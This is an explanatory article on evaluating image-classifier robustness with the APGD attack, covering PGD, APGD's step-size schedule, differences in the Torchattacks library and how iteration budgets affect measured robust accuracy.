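# Measuring adversarial robustness with APGD attacks

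## What robust accuracy measures and how PGD estimates it

Auto-PGD (APGD) is an algorithm that searches for small changes to an image that make an image classifier mislabel it. Researchers run it on a set of test images, and the share that the classifier still labels correctly is an estimate of its robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced APGD as an improved version of projected gradient descent (PGD), then the most popular attack for this purpose. The paper also included APGD in AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that has since become a common benchmark. APGD keeps the core of PGD and mostly changes how the step size evolves.

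An image with such a change is an adversarial example. The change is often too subtle for a person to notice. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes that classifiers mislabel adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

### From pixels to a loss

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

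$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy (CE) loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class $y$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Suppose a picture of a cat produces logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. If a small change to the pixels moves the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and 0, the probability of cat falls to 0.38, the loss rises to 0.97, and the prediction changes to dog.

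Training changes the network's weights to lower this loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. The attacker's goal is a wrong label, and a higher loss does not always mean the label is wrong. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the classifier is right and the loss is 0.92. With 0.45, 0.55 and 0, it is wrong, but the loss is lower, at 0.80.

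### The threat model

"Small" needs a definition, since otherwise the attacker could replace the picture of a cat with one of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the evaluations discussed here, the goal is usually any wrong label, and the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting). The assumption of full knowledge comes from cryptography, where a system should stay secure even if its design is public. From here on, "threat model" refers only to capabilities, meaning the set of changes the attacker may make to an input. A norm, a maximum size and the range of valid pixel values define that set.

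A norm measures the size of a perturbation $\delta$, the list of changes to the individual pixel values. Two norms dominate the field:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Suppose a greyscale image has three pixels, with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and an attacker adds the perturbation $(0.03, -0.04, 0)$. Its l-infinity norm is 0.04, the size of the largest change to any pixel, and its l2 norm is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016} = 0.05$. If the attacker also changes the third pixel by 0.04, the l-infinity norm stays at 0.04, but the l2 norm grows to 0.064. An l-infinity bound therefore lets the attacker change every pixel by the full bound at once, while under an l2 bound, changing one pixel more leaves less room to change the others.

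The radius, $\epsilon$, is the largest norm that a perturbation may have. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use fixed reference radii in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, these are 8/255 in l-infinity (about 0.031, or 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale) and 0.5 in l2. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, the l-infinity radius is 4/255. They took these radii from the literature, where the standard values were small enough that the true label should stay the same.

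The range of valid pixel values matters less, but it still limits how much some pixels can change. A pixel at 0.99 cannot rise by 0.031, even if the radius allows it, because the maximum value is 1.

### Why an attack gives an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. In symbols, for $n$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, classifier $f$ and allowed perturbations $\Delta(x_i)$:

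$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta(x_i) \,\big]$$

Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because the classifier must be correct on every allowed version of an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and at radius 8/255 most of them can take 17 different levels, so the number of allowed images around a single photograph has thousands of digits, far too many to test. Exact methods that avoid testing each image do not scale to large networks either, and Croce and colleagues cite proofs that the exact computation is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves all cases in reasonable time) even for single-layer networks.

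Robust accuracy requires the classifier to be correct under every allowed perturbation, but an attack tests only the ones its search reaches. If the search finds a perturbation that changes the predicted label, the classifier is not robust on that image. If it finds none, the classifier may be robust there, or the search may have been poor. The attack can therefore err only by missing adversarial examples that exist, so the share of images that survive it is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

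Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and the classifier labels 870 of them correctly without any attack. Its clean accuracy is 87%. An attack then finds adversarial examples for 350 of the 870, which leaves 520, and the estimate of robust accuracy is 52%. The true value for these images is 52% or less. A second attack might succeed on only 330 images, which by itself would suggest 54%, but that does not raise the bound again, because the first attack's 350 adversarial examples still exist. If 30 of the second attack's successes are images that the first attack missed, the two together have broken 380, and the bound falls to 49%. More attacks, or stronger ones, can only lower it. (All this concerns the 1,000 images at hand. As an estimate for new images from the same source, the figure also carries ordinary sampling error, here about 1.6 percentage points either way for one standard error.)

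The upper bound an attack gives can be far above the true robust accuracy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 0.7, based only on a weak attack. An attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, so it can be right for only one class, and its robust accuracy on a balanced ten-class dataset is at most 10%. The reported 70% was still a valid upper bound, but too loose to be useful.

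Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for particular images, that no allowed perturbation changes the label. This bound is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks whose training did not involve the certificate, which is why Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds. Occasionally the two bounds are close. For one network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, at an l-infinity radius of 0.3, Croce and Hein list a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an upper bound from AutoAttack of 93.96%, which leaves the robustness of 64 of the 10,000 test images undetermined. Evaluations of large photograph classifiers seldom include such close bounds, and a reader who sees a single robust accuracy figure should assume that it comes without a lower bound.

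### One step of PGD

PGD searches the allowed set by following the gradient of the loss. Each entry of the gradient $g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$ is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. The attack starts at the original image or at a random point in the allowed set. It then repeatedly takes a step that should raise the loss and, if the step leaves the allowed set, projects the result back into it.

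$$x^{(t+1)} = P\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\, d^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $d^{(t)}$ is the direction and $P$ is the projection. Both $d$ and $P$ depend on the norm.

In l-infinity the direction is the sign of the gradient, $d = \operatorname{sign}(g)$, so every pixel value moves by the full step, regardless of the size of its gradient entry. This works because an l-infinity bound caps each pixel separately. If the loss is roughly linear over one step, it rises most when every pixel moves as far as the cap permits in the direction that increases the loss. The projection then clips each value to within the radius of the original and to the valid pixel range. For example, suppose the original image is $(100, 200, 3)$ on the 0–255 scale, the radius is 8 and the step size is 2. If the attack has reached $(107, 196, 1)$ and the gradient there is $(0.02, -0.005, -0.9)$, the signs are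 $(+1, -1, -1)$ and the step leads to $(109, 194, -1)$. The first value is now 9 away from the original, so it is clipped to 108. The second is within bounds, and the third is below 0, so it is clipped to 0. The new point is $(108, 194, 0)$.

An l2 attack uses the sizes of the gradient's entries as well as their signs. The direction is the gradient divided by its l2 norm, $d = g / \|g\|_2$, so each step has length $\alpha$ regardless of how steep the loss is. If the resulting perturbation is longer than $\epsilon$, the projection multiplies all of it by $\epsilon / \|\delta\|_2$. Suppose the radius is 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and the current perturbation is $(0.3, 0.4, 0)$, which has norm 0.5 and is therefore on the boundary. If the gradient is $(0.03, 0, 0.04)$, its norm is 0.05 and the normalised direction is $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The step gives $(0.36, 0.4, 0.08)$, which has norm 0.544, and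 rescaling by $0.5/0.544$ brings it back to about $(0.331, 0.368, 0.074)$. The perturbation has the same length as before but a slightly different direction, as happens in many of the steps after an l2 attack reaches the boundary. The attack then clips the image to the valid pixel range, which can only move values towards the original and so cannot push the perturbation outside the radius.

### Where PGD came from

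PGD extends the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues described in 2014. FGSM takes a single step of the full radius in the direction of the sign of the gradient. It takes little compute, but it relies on the loss being close to linear over that whole step.

Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method repeats the step with a small size and clips the result after each one. They moved each pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale per step and ran the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$ iterations, which is ten when $\epsilon = 8$. They described this number as a heuristic, chosen to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the allowed set while keeping the computation manageable.

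Mądry and colleagues recognised the procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard tool of constrained optimisation, and started it from random points. The loss has many separate local maxima within the allowed set, so it is not obvious that PGD finds anything close to the worst perturbation. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD.

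That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a hundred thousand runs with the same step rule can all stall at about the same loss while a better rule reaches a higher one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist. Croce and Hein later observed this stalling in PGD with a fixed step size. APGD, which adapts the step size as it runs, reached higher losses on the same networks.

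The same 2017 paper made PGD a method of training as well as of testing. Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 at radius 8. The attack has to be reasonably strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large radii, the networks overfitted to FGSM's narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness against PGD.

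Most of the leading robust classifiers are based on this method, which lowers their clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models in the l-infinity track that had an ordinary counterpart with exactly the same architecture and a published clean accuracy, the average loss was 7.92 percentage points. The most robust model in that track had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of at most 75.28%, as measured by AutoAttack.

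### Three choices behind every figure

Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy at a radius of 8/255. With the same weights, test images and radius, FGSM left 56.1% of the images correctly labelled, seven-step PGD left 50.0%, and twenty-step PGD left 45.8%. For a CIFAR-10 network by the same group with 87.14% clean accuracy, Croce and Hein list a published robust accuracy of 47.04%, which AutoAttack lowered to 44.04%. Each of these figures is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, and the lowest for each network is the best bound so far.

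The result of a PGD attack depends on several choices, the most visible of which is the number of iterations. Evaluators often report more than one setting to check whether the attack has converged. For instance, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports PGD with 20 and 100 steps alongside AutoAttack. The result also depends on the loss that the attack maximises. Cross-entropy is the traditional choice, but its gradient can vanish when a classifier is very confident, leaving the attack with no gradient to follow.

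The number of iterations and the loss affect how loose the bound is, while the norm and the radius change the quantity that the attack bounds. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), one network adversarially trained at a radius of 0.1 kept 72.98% accuracy under a strong PGD attack at that radius, but 8.35% at a radius of 0.2.

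## How APGD sets its step size

Croce and Hein designed APGD to address three weaknesses of PGD: it uses a fixed step size, does not account for the total number of iterations, and does not adjust when the loss stops rising.

A fixed step size can keep PGD from reaching the maximum of the loss. Suppose that only one pixel matters, that the radius is 8 on the 0–255 scale, and that the loss peaks when the pixel is 5 above its original value. With a step of 2, PGD moves the pixel to +2, +4 and +6. Because +6 is past the peak, the next step goes back to +4, and the pixel alternates between +4 and +6 for the rest of the run. A step of 1 would reach +5, but smaller steps search less of the allowed region in the same number of iterations, which matters when an image has thousands of pixel values and the loss has many local maxima. Croce and Hein note that a fixed step does not guarantee convergence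 even on convex problems, where PGD cannot get stuck in a separate local optimum.

PGD does not adjust its steps to the length of the run. From the same starting point, the first 20 steps of a 1,000-step run are identical to a 20-step run, and the other 980 help only if the loss is still rising, which it usually isn't. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven fixed step sizes from twice the radius down to a hundredth of it. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, which did not give better final results. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

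APGD starts with very large steps and makes them smaller as the run goes on. Large steps search widely across the allowed set (Croce and Hein call this exploration), and small steps climb towards the top of whatever hill the search has found (exploitation). The budget determines when the step size may shrink, and the recent loss values determine whether it does. In outline:

```
step = 2 * radius
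x = best = starting point
for t = 1, 2, ..., budget:
    z     = project(x + step * direction)
    x_new = project(x + 0.75 * (z - x) + 0.25 * (x - x_previous))
    if loss(x_new) > loss(best): best = x_new
    if t is a checkpoint and progress was poor:
        step  = step / 2
        x_new = best
    x_previous, x = x, x_new
```

### The step and the momentum term

The line that computes `z` is an ordinary PGD step, and its direction depends on the norm as before. The step size starts unusually large, at twice the radius. This is the full width of the allowed set, so the first steps are as large as they can usefully be. In l-infinity, a step of that size moves every pixel value to one edge of its allowed range, wherever it was before.

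The next line adds momentum by combining 75% of the move to `z` with 25% of the previous move. Croce and Hein call 0.75 the momentum coefficient, which can mislead because it is the weight on the new step. They wanted earlier steps to have some influence because the first steps are so large. The first step has no previous move to include, so it goes all the way to `z`.

In the one-pixel example, a radius of 8 gives an initial step of 16. The random starting point puts the pixel at +3, where the gradient is positive. The step leads to +19, which the projection clips to +8. If the gradient then turns negative, plain PGD with this step size would move the pixel to −8. APGD moves it by 0.75 × (−16) = −12 and adds a quarter of the previous move, 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, which leaves it at −2.75. If the gradient stays negative, the next step moves the pixel by 0.75 × (−5.25) plus 0.25 × (−10.75). This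 takes it to −9.375, which the projection clips to −8. So a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign can settle at values between the edges even while the steps are very large, while a pixel with a consistent gradient soon reaches its edge.

APGD also stores the point with the highest loss so far. This requires no extra loss evaluations, since the attack already computes the loss at every new point when it computes the gradient.

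### When the step size halves

At certain iterations, the checkpoints $w_1, w_2, \dots$, APGD looks back over the interval since the previous checkpoint and halves the step size if either of two conditions holds. Condition 1 is that the loss rose on too few steps:

$$\sum_{i=w_{j-1}}^{w_j-1} \mathbf{1}\big[L(x^{(i+1)}) > L(x^{(i)})\big] < 0.75\,(w_j - w_{j-1})$$

The left side is the number of steps in the interval that raised the loss, and the right side is three quarters of all steps in the interval. Every increase counts equally, whether it is 0.001 or 1.

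Condition 2 holds when the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not shrink at that checkpoint. It detects runs in which most steps raise the loss but the best loss stays the same. Suppose the loss over a 16-step interval goes 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.82, then drops back to 0.70 and repeats the pattern, and an earlier interval had already reached 0.82. Twelve of the 16 steps raise the loss, which is exactly 75%, so Condition 1 does not hold. The best loss is still 0.82, however, so Condition 2 halves the step size. The requirement that the step size did not shrink at the last checkpoint gives a newly halved step size at least one interval before Condition 2 can apply to it, but Condition 1 can still halve it at the next checkpoint.

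After halving the step size, APGD continues from the best point found so far. Smaller steps search a smaller area, and Croce and Hein argue that this area should surround the best point. The momentum term in the next step includes a quarter of the jump back to that point, so the step does not follow the gradient alone. If neither condition holds, APGD keeps the same step size and continues from its current point, even if the loss there is below the best so far.

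The step size never grows, so a run that shrinks it too early cannot return to a wide search. Smaller steps also tend to raise the loss more often, though by less each time. Condition 1 is therefore less likely to be met as the step shrinks, and the loss can keep rising slowly until the iteration budget runs out.

### The checkpoint schedule

The checkpoints are fractions of the iteration budget $N$, rounded up to whole numbers: $w_j = \lceil p_j N \rceil$. The fractions start at $p_0 = 0$ and $p_1 = 0.22$, and the rest follow from

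$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\{\,p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06\,\}$$

Each interval is therefore shorter than the one before by 3% of the budget, until the intervals reach a minimum of 6%. The second interval is 0.22 − 0.03 = 0.19, which puts $p_2$ at 0.41. The third is 0.16, which puts $p_3$ at 0.57. After 0.87, subtracting 0.03 again would give an interval of 0.04, so the minimum of 0.06 applies and the next fraction is 0.93. The one after that is 0.99, and another interval would extend past the end of the run.

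For 100 iterations, the schedule is as follows. The last column gives the step size if every check halves it.

| Checkpoint | Steps in the interval | Rises that avoid Condition 1 | Smallest possible step size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | radius |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | radius/2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | radius/4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | radius/8 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | radius/16 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | radius/32 |
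| 93 | 6 | 5 | radius/64 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | radius/128 |

At most eight halvings are possible, which take the step from twice the radius to 1/128 of it. At a radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the step starts at 16 and can fall to 0.0625, a sixteenth of one pixel level. (The attack works with decimal pixel values and does not round them to whole levels.)

The first interval is the longest because Croce and Hein wanted a long exploration phase. They cite the success of random restarts in ordinary PGD as evidence that searching the whole allowed set is worthwhile. The interval also grows with the budget. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint is at 220, so the first 100 steps all use a step size of twice the radius. A 1,000-step run stopped after 100 steps is therefore much less refined than a run with a budget of 100, which has had eight chances to shrink its step size by then. In Croce and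 Hein's experiments, the loss rose more slowly under larger budgets but ended higher.

With a budget of 10 iterations, the checkpoints are much closer together. The formula gives 2.2, 4.1, 5.7, 7, 8, 8.7, 9.3 and 9.9, which round up to 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 10. The first check comes at iteration 3, so exploration may end after only a few steps. The 75% threshold also requires the loss to rise at every step. An interval of three steps needs 2.25 rises, so all three must be rises, and an interval of two steps needs both. From iteration 6 on, each interval has a single step. One drop in the loss anywhere is therefore enough to halve the step size, whereas a run of 100 iterations tolerates five drops in its first interval.

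### One interval by hand

Take a run with a budget of 100 that has reached checkpoint 80. The step size is a quarter of the radius and did not shrink at this checkpoint, and the best loss so far is 0.91. The next seven steps go as follows:

| Step | 80 | 81 | 82 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 86 | 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Rise | | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

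The loss rose on five of seven steps, which is below the threshold of 0.75 × 7 = 5.25, so Condition 1 holds. Condition 2 does not, because the best loss improved from 0.91 to 0.97. One condition is enough, so APGD reduces the step size to an eighth of the radius and returns to the image from step 85, where the loss was 0.97.

Suppose the next six losses are 0.98, 1.00, 1.01, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.03. Five of the six steps raised the loss, which exceeds the threshold of 4.5, and the best loss has improved. Neither condition for halving the step size holds at checkpoint 93, so it stays at an eighth of the radius for the next interval.

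The rule can be sensitive to small differences in the loss. If the loss at step 83 had been 0.94 instead of 0.90, six of the seven steps would have been rises and the step size would have stayed at a quarter of the radius, even though the best loss and the best image would have been the same. Counting rises makes the rule independent of the scale of the loss, which helps it work unchanged on many networks, but it also ignores how fast the loss is growing.

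### From pseudocode to a library

Many evaluators run APGD from a library, and the details there can differ from the paper. Torchattacks, a collection of attacks for the PyTorch deep learning framework, is one example. It follows the same scheme, with the same initial step, momentum and threshold, and it tracks a separate step size and best point for each image in a batch. Its checkpoints, however, come from a different calculation. The library computes the first interval, the decrement and the minimum interval as whole numbers of steps, rounds each one down (but never below 1), and then counts forward. The paper rounds only the finished checkpoints, and rounds them up. For 100 iterations the two methods agree, but for smaller budgets they can diverge a lot:

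| Budget | Checkpoints from the published formula | Checkpoints in Torchattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, then every step to 10 |
| 20 | 5, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 19, 20 | 4, 7, 9, then every step from 10 to 20 |
| 50 | 11, 21, 29, 35, 40, 44, 47, 50 | 11, 21, 30, 38, 45 |
| 100 | 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93, 99 | the same |

With a budget of 50 iterations, the interval between checks should shrink by 1.5 iterations each time, but the library rounds this to 1. The intervals then shrink too slowly, so only five checks fit into the run and the step size cannot fall below a sixteenth of the radius. With a budget of 20, the intervals shrink too quickly, and the run has 14 checks.

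This matters because the library's default is 10 steps, a tenth of what Croce and Hein use in AutoAttack. With the default settings, the attack takes two steps at full size before the first check. To judge whether step 1 raised the loss, the code compares the loss after that step with zero instead of with the loss at the starting point. The cross-entropy loss is positive, so step 1 always counts as a rise and the decision depends on step 2 alone. The library also offers the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which compares the true class with its strongest rival and is negative or zero while the image is correctly classified. With that loss, step 1 counts as a failure for every image that is still correctly classified after it. One rise in two steps is below the threshold, so at the default budget the step size for each of these images halves after step 2, even if both steps raised the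 loss. With 100 steps, the error affects one comparison out of 22 and hardly matters.

Several smaller differences change the rule at the margins:

- Condition 1 in the paper needs fewer than 75% rises, while the library also halves the step at exactly 75%. With 100 steps this makes a difference only at checkpoint 57, where 12 rises out of 16 are exactly three quarters.
- Condition 2 cannot apply at the library's first check, because the code starts as if the step size had just shrunk.
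- After a return to the best point, the library compares the next loss with the one at the abandoned point. In the run above, step 88 would count as a rise with a loss of 0.965, although it started from 0.97.
- In the published pseudocode, the check at checkpoint 99 comes after the hundredth step, too late for the eighth halving to affect anything. The library checks after step 99, so its last step can use the full reduction to radius/128.

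The pseudocode takes the starting point as an input, while the library always draws a random one. For l-infinity, the library scales uniform noise so that the largest change equals the radius. For l2, it starts on the boundary in a random direction. It then clips the result to the valid pixel range. The restarts setting defaults to 1, which means one run in total. The default seed is fixed, so every call uses the same random numbers, and repeating a call on the same batch is not an independent second attempt.

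The library also differs from the pseudocode in what it returns. The pseudocode returns the point with the highest loss, but the model may still classify that point correctly, as the example with three classes showed. The library therefore counts an image as broken if the model misclassifies any point on the path, including the random start. For images that survive, it returns the unmodified original. This works for measuring accuracy, but it makes the average loss over the returned images a poor measure of how well the attack maximised the loss.

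Torchattacks has a separate targeted version, which aims at each wrong class in turn and also defaults to 10 steps per class. A more serious error is that its l2 code moves every image in the batch by the first image's step size. The code still counts rises in the loss for the other images and returns them to their best points, but halving their step sizes doesn't change how far they move. The measured robust accuracy can therefore depend on how the evaluator groups images into batches, unless the batch size is one.

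These deviations can make the upper bound looser, but it remains valid. They also mean that results reported as "APGD with 10 steps" in two papers may come from noticeably different attacks, so the library and the number of steps belong in the report alongside the radius.

### What "parameter-free" means

APGD's step-size scheme contains at least seven constants: the initial step of twice the radius, the weight of 0.75 in the momentum term, the success threshold of 0.75, the division by 2, and the values 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 in the schedule. Croce and Hein acknowledge that these could be adjusted. They call their attacks parameter-free in the sense that nobody adjusts the constants from one evaluation to the next. They use the same values for all datasets, networks and norms in their experiments, and leave only the number of iterations free. In AutoAttack they fix that too, at 100.

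The evaluator still has to choose the norm, the radius and the loss, and a library may let users change values that the paper fixed. Torchattacks, for instance, lets the user change the success threshold but hard-codes the momentum weight and the schedule constants.

In Croce and Hein's comparisons, PGD's results depended heavily on its step size, and the best fixed step size varied from one network to another. A researcher who tests a new defence with a single step size may happen to pick one that works badly on that network, and unintentionally report too high a robust accuracy. APGD fixes its constants so that the researcher does not have to choose a step size, but the same constants cannot be ideal for every network. On some defences, PGD with its step size held at twice the radius did better than APGD. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so much that following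 the gradient closely stops working, and that such large steps act as a kind of informed random search. On networks like these, APGD should not respond to a loss that does not rise by halving the step size.

The l1 version of APGD has its own rule for the step size, and Liu and colleagues later changed how an attack divides its iterations between images. APGD gives every image in a run the same iteration budget, including images that are very unlikely to break. Their attack, A3 (Adaptive Auto Attack), uses statistics gathered during the run to identify and abandon images that are hard to attack. They report that A3 found lower robust accuracy than existing methods on all of the nearly 50 defended networks they tested, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. A3 also won first place among 1,681 teams in a competition at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. Abandoning hard images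 is only one part of A3, so these results do not show how much of the gain comes from it. An abandoned image counts as correctly classified, so giving up early can only loosen the upper bound on robust accuracy.

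## How the iteration budget changes the result

A larger iteration budget takes more compute and usually lowers the measured robust accuracy. The size of the drop depends on the network, the norm, and whether the extra iterations go into one longer run or several separate ones.

### Six budgets on four networks

Croce and Hein compared iteration budgets for APGD in the same experiment in which they ran PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes. They attacked four robust networks, using 1,000 test images for each. Two came from Mądry and colleagues, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. The other two came from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output under a perturbation. Every attack maximised the cross-entropy loss under an l-infinity bound. They ran APGD separately with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. For every iteration,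 they plotted the best loss so far, averaged over the images, and the share of images on which the attack had not yet succeeded.

At every budget, APGD reached a higher average loss than PGD did with any of the step sizes tested. It also left a lower robust accuracy, "always" according to the main text and "almost always" according to the plot's caption. Croce and Hein repeated the comparison using PGD without momentum, which did even worse on MNIST.

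The plots come without a table of values, but a related experiment indicates the size of the gain. Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness and gave both methods 100 iterations and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, the PGD version that was most often the best reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD reduced it to 54.00%. APGD beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 networks. At an equal budget, the better step rule lowers robust accuracy by a little under one additional percentage point on average, though the difference can be much larger or smaller on single networks.

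PGD levels off because its fixed-size step keeps jumping over any best value that lies inside a pixel's range, as in the one-pixel example. Starting with a tiny step doesn't solve this. With a step of a hundredth of the radius, a pixel needs 100 steps to move from its original value to the edge, and the run climbs toward the local maximum nearest its starting point.

APGD spaces its checkpoints in proportion to the iteration budget, so longer runs refine their result later. By iteration 100, a run with a budget of 100 has passed all eight of its checkpoints, one with 200 has passed two, one with 400 has passed one, and one with 1,000 has passed none. The loss therefore rises more slowly in the longest run. It ends higher because that run takes ten times as many steps at each step size as the shortest, and because its longer search may have found a region where the loss can go higher.

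An evaluator who takes the robust accuracy at step 100 of a 1,000-step run will overstate the robust accuracy that a 100-step run would give. From the same starting point, the two runs are identical for 22 steps, until the shorter one reaches its first checkpoint, and can then diverge. The longer run may even fail to fool the model on an image where the shorter run succeeded.

### Steps, restarts and target classes

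An evaluator can also use extra compute for restarts, or for separate runs that each target a different wrong class. A longer run searches more thoroughly from one starting point. Restarts help when the loss has many separate maxima and a single run ends on a low one. Targeted runs push the image towards classes that an untargeted run might never approach.

Queries make these options comparable. Each APGD iteration needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so a 100-step run costs 200 queries per image. (One more forward pass checks the final point.) The total for a set of runs is roughly

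$$\text{queries per image} \approx 2 \times \text{steps per run} \times \text{number of runs}$$

where each restart and each target class counts as a run.

| Attack | Runs | Steps per run | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with the Torchattacks default | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| APGD on cross-entropy, as in AutoAttack | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| APGD with five restarts | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| APGD aimed at nine target classes, as in AutoAttack | 9 | 100 | 1,800 |
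| APGD with the largest budget above | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| PGD variant of Qin and colleagues | 180 | 200 | 72,000 |

The last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), in which Qin and colleagues tested their own CIFAR-10 network with 180 restarts of 200 steps. On a graphics card that makes 10,000 passes per second, a single 100-step run on 10,000 test images would take 200 seconds. Qin and colleagues' evaluation would take 20 hours on the same card if every image went through every run.

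They reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%. On the same network, Croce and Hein measured 55.70% with a single 100-step run of APGD on cross-entropy, 52.85% with the nine targeted runs, and 52.84% with all of AutoAttack. The 180 restarts gave a bound almost three points lower than the single run did. They used 40 times as many queries as the targeted runs but lowered the bound by only 0.04 points more, or four images in 10,000 if both evaluations used the full test set. Some of the difference between these figures comes from the loss rather than the number of queries, but the comparison shows how little more restarts can add once an evaluation has tried a few different targets. Of the 49 published figures that Croce and Hein checked for deterministic networks, the 52.81% was the only one that AutoAttack did not lower.

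The formula gives the compute for an image that goes through every run, but an evaluator can drop an image as soon as one run breaks it. AutoAttack saves compute this way by running its four attacks in sequence and passing on only the images that are still correctly classified. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured how many queries AutoAttack uses. In l-infinity, it used 192 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 network that it broke completely, about as many as one APGD run uses. On a network with a robust accuracy of 67.8%, it used 6,691. Across their networks, the number of queries rises almost linearly with robust accuracy, which implies that an image that survives all four attacks takes nearly 10,000 queries and that most of the compute in a robustness evaluation goes to such images.

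Query counts are only a rough guide to running time. A backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass, and some implementations are slower than others. In one benchmark, the original APGD code took 711 seconds for about 1,530 queries per image, while a plain PGD from another library took 282 seconds for 1,990.

### AttackBench and its limit of 2,000 queries

That benchmark, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), was designed to compare attacks under the same query limit. Papers that propose an attack often give it more queries than the attacks it is compared with, or count iterations even though some attacks make several passes per iteration. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 queries per image. An attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per step can therefore run for 1,000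 steps.

The benchmark enforces the limit with a wrapper around the network that counts the passes. After 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code keeps running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also stores the smallest successful perturbation, which still counts if the attack later moves away from it.

AttackBench ranks attacks by how small their successful perturbations are. This suits minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. APGD needs a fixed radius, so the benchmark runs it ten times per image at different radii. In l-infinity, the search starts at a radius of 1/255, doubling it after a failure and halving it after a success. Once it has both a failure and a success, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest radius that failed and the smallest that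 succeeded. If APGD can break an image at a radius of 5.3/255 but no lower, the search tries 1, 2 and 4 (in units of 1/255), which fail, and then 8, which succeeds. It then tries 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125, and records 5.3125 as the smallest successful radius.

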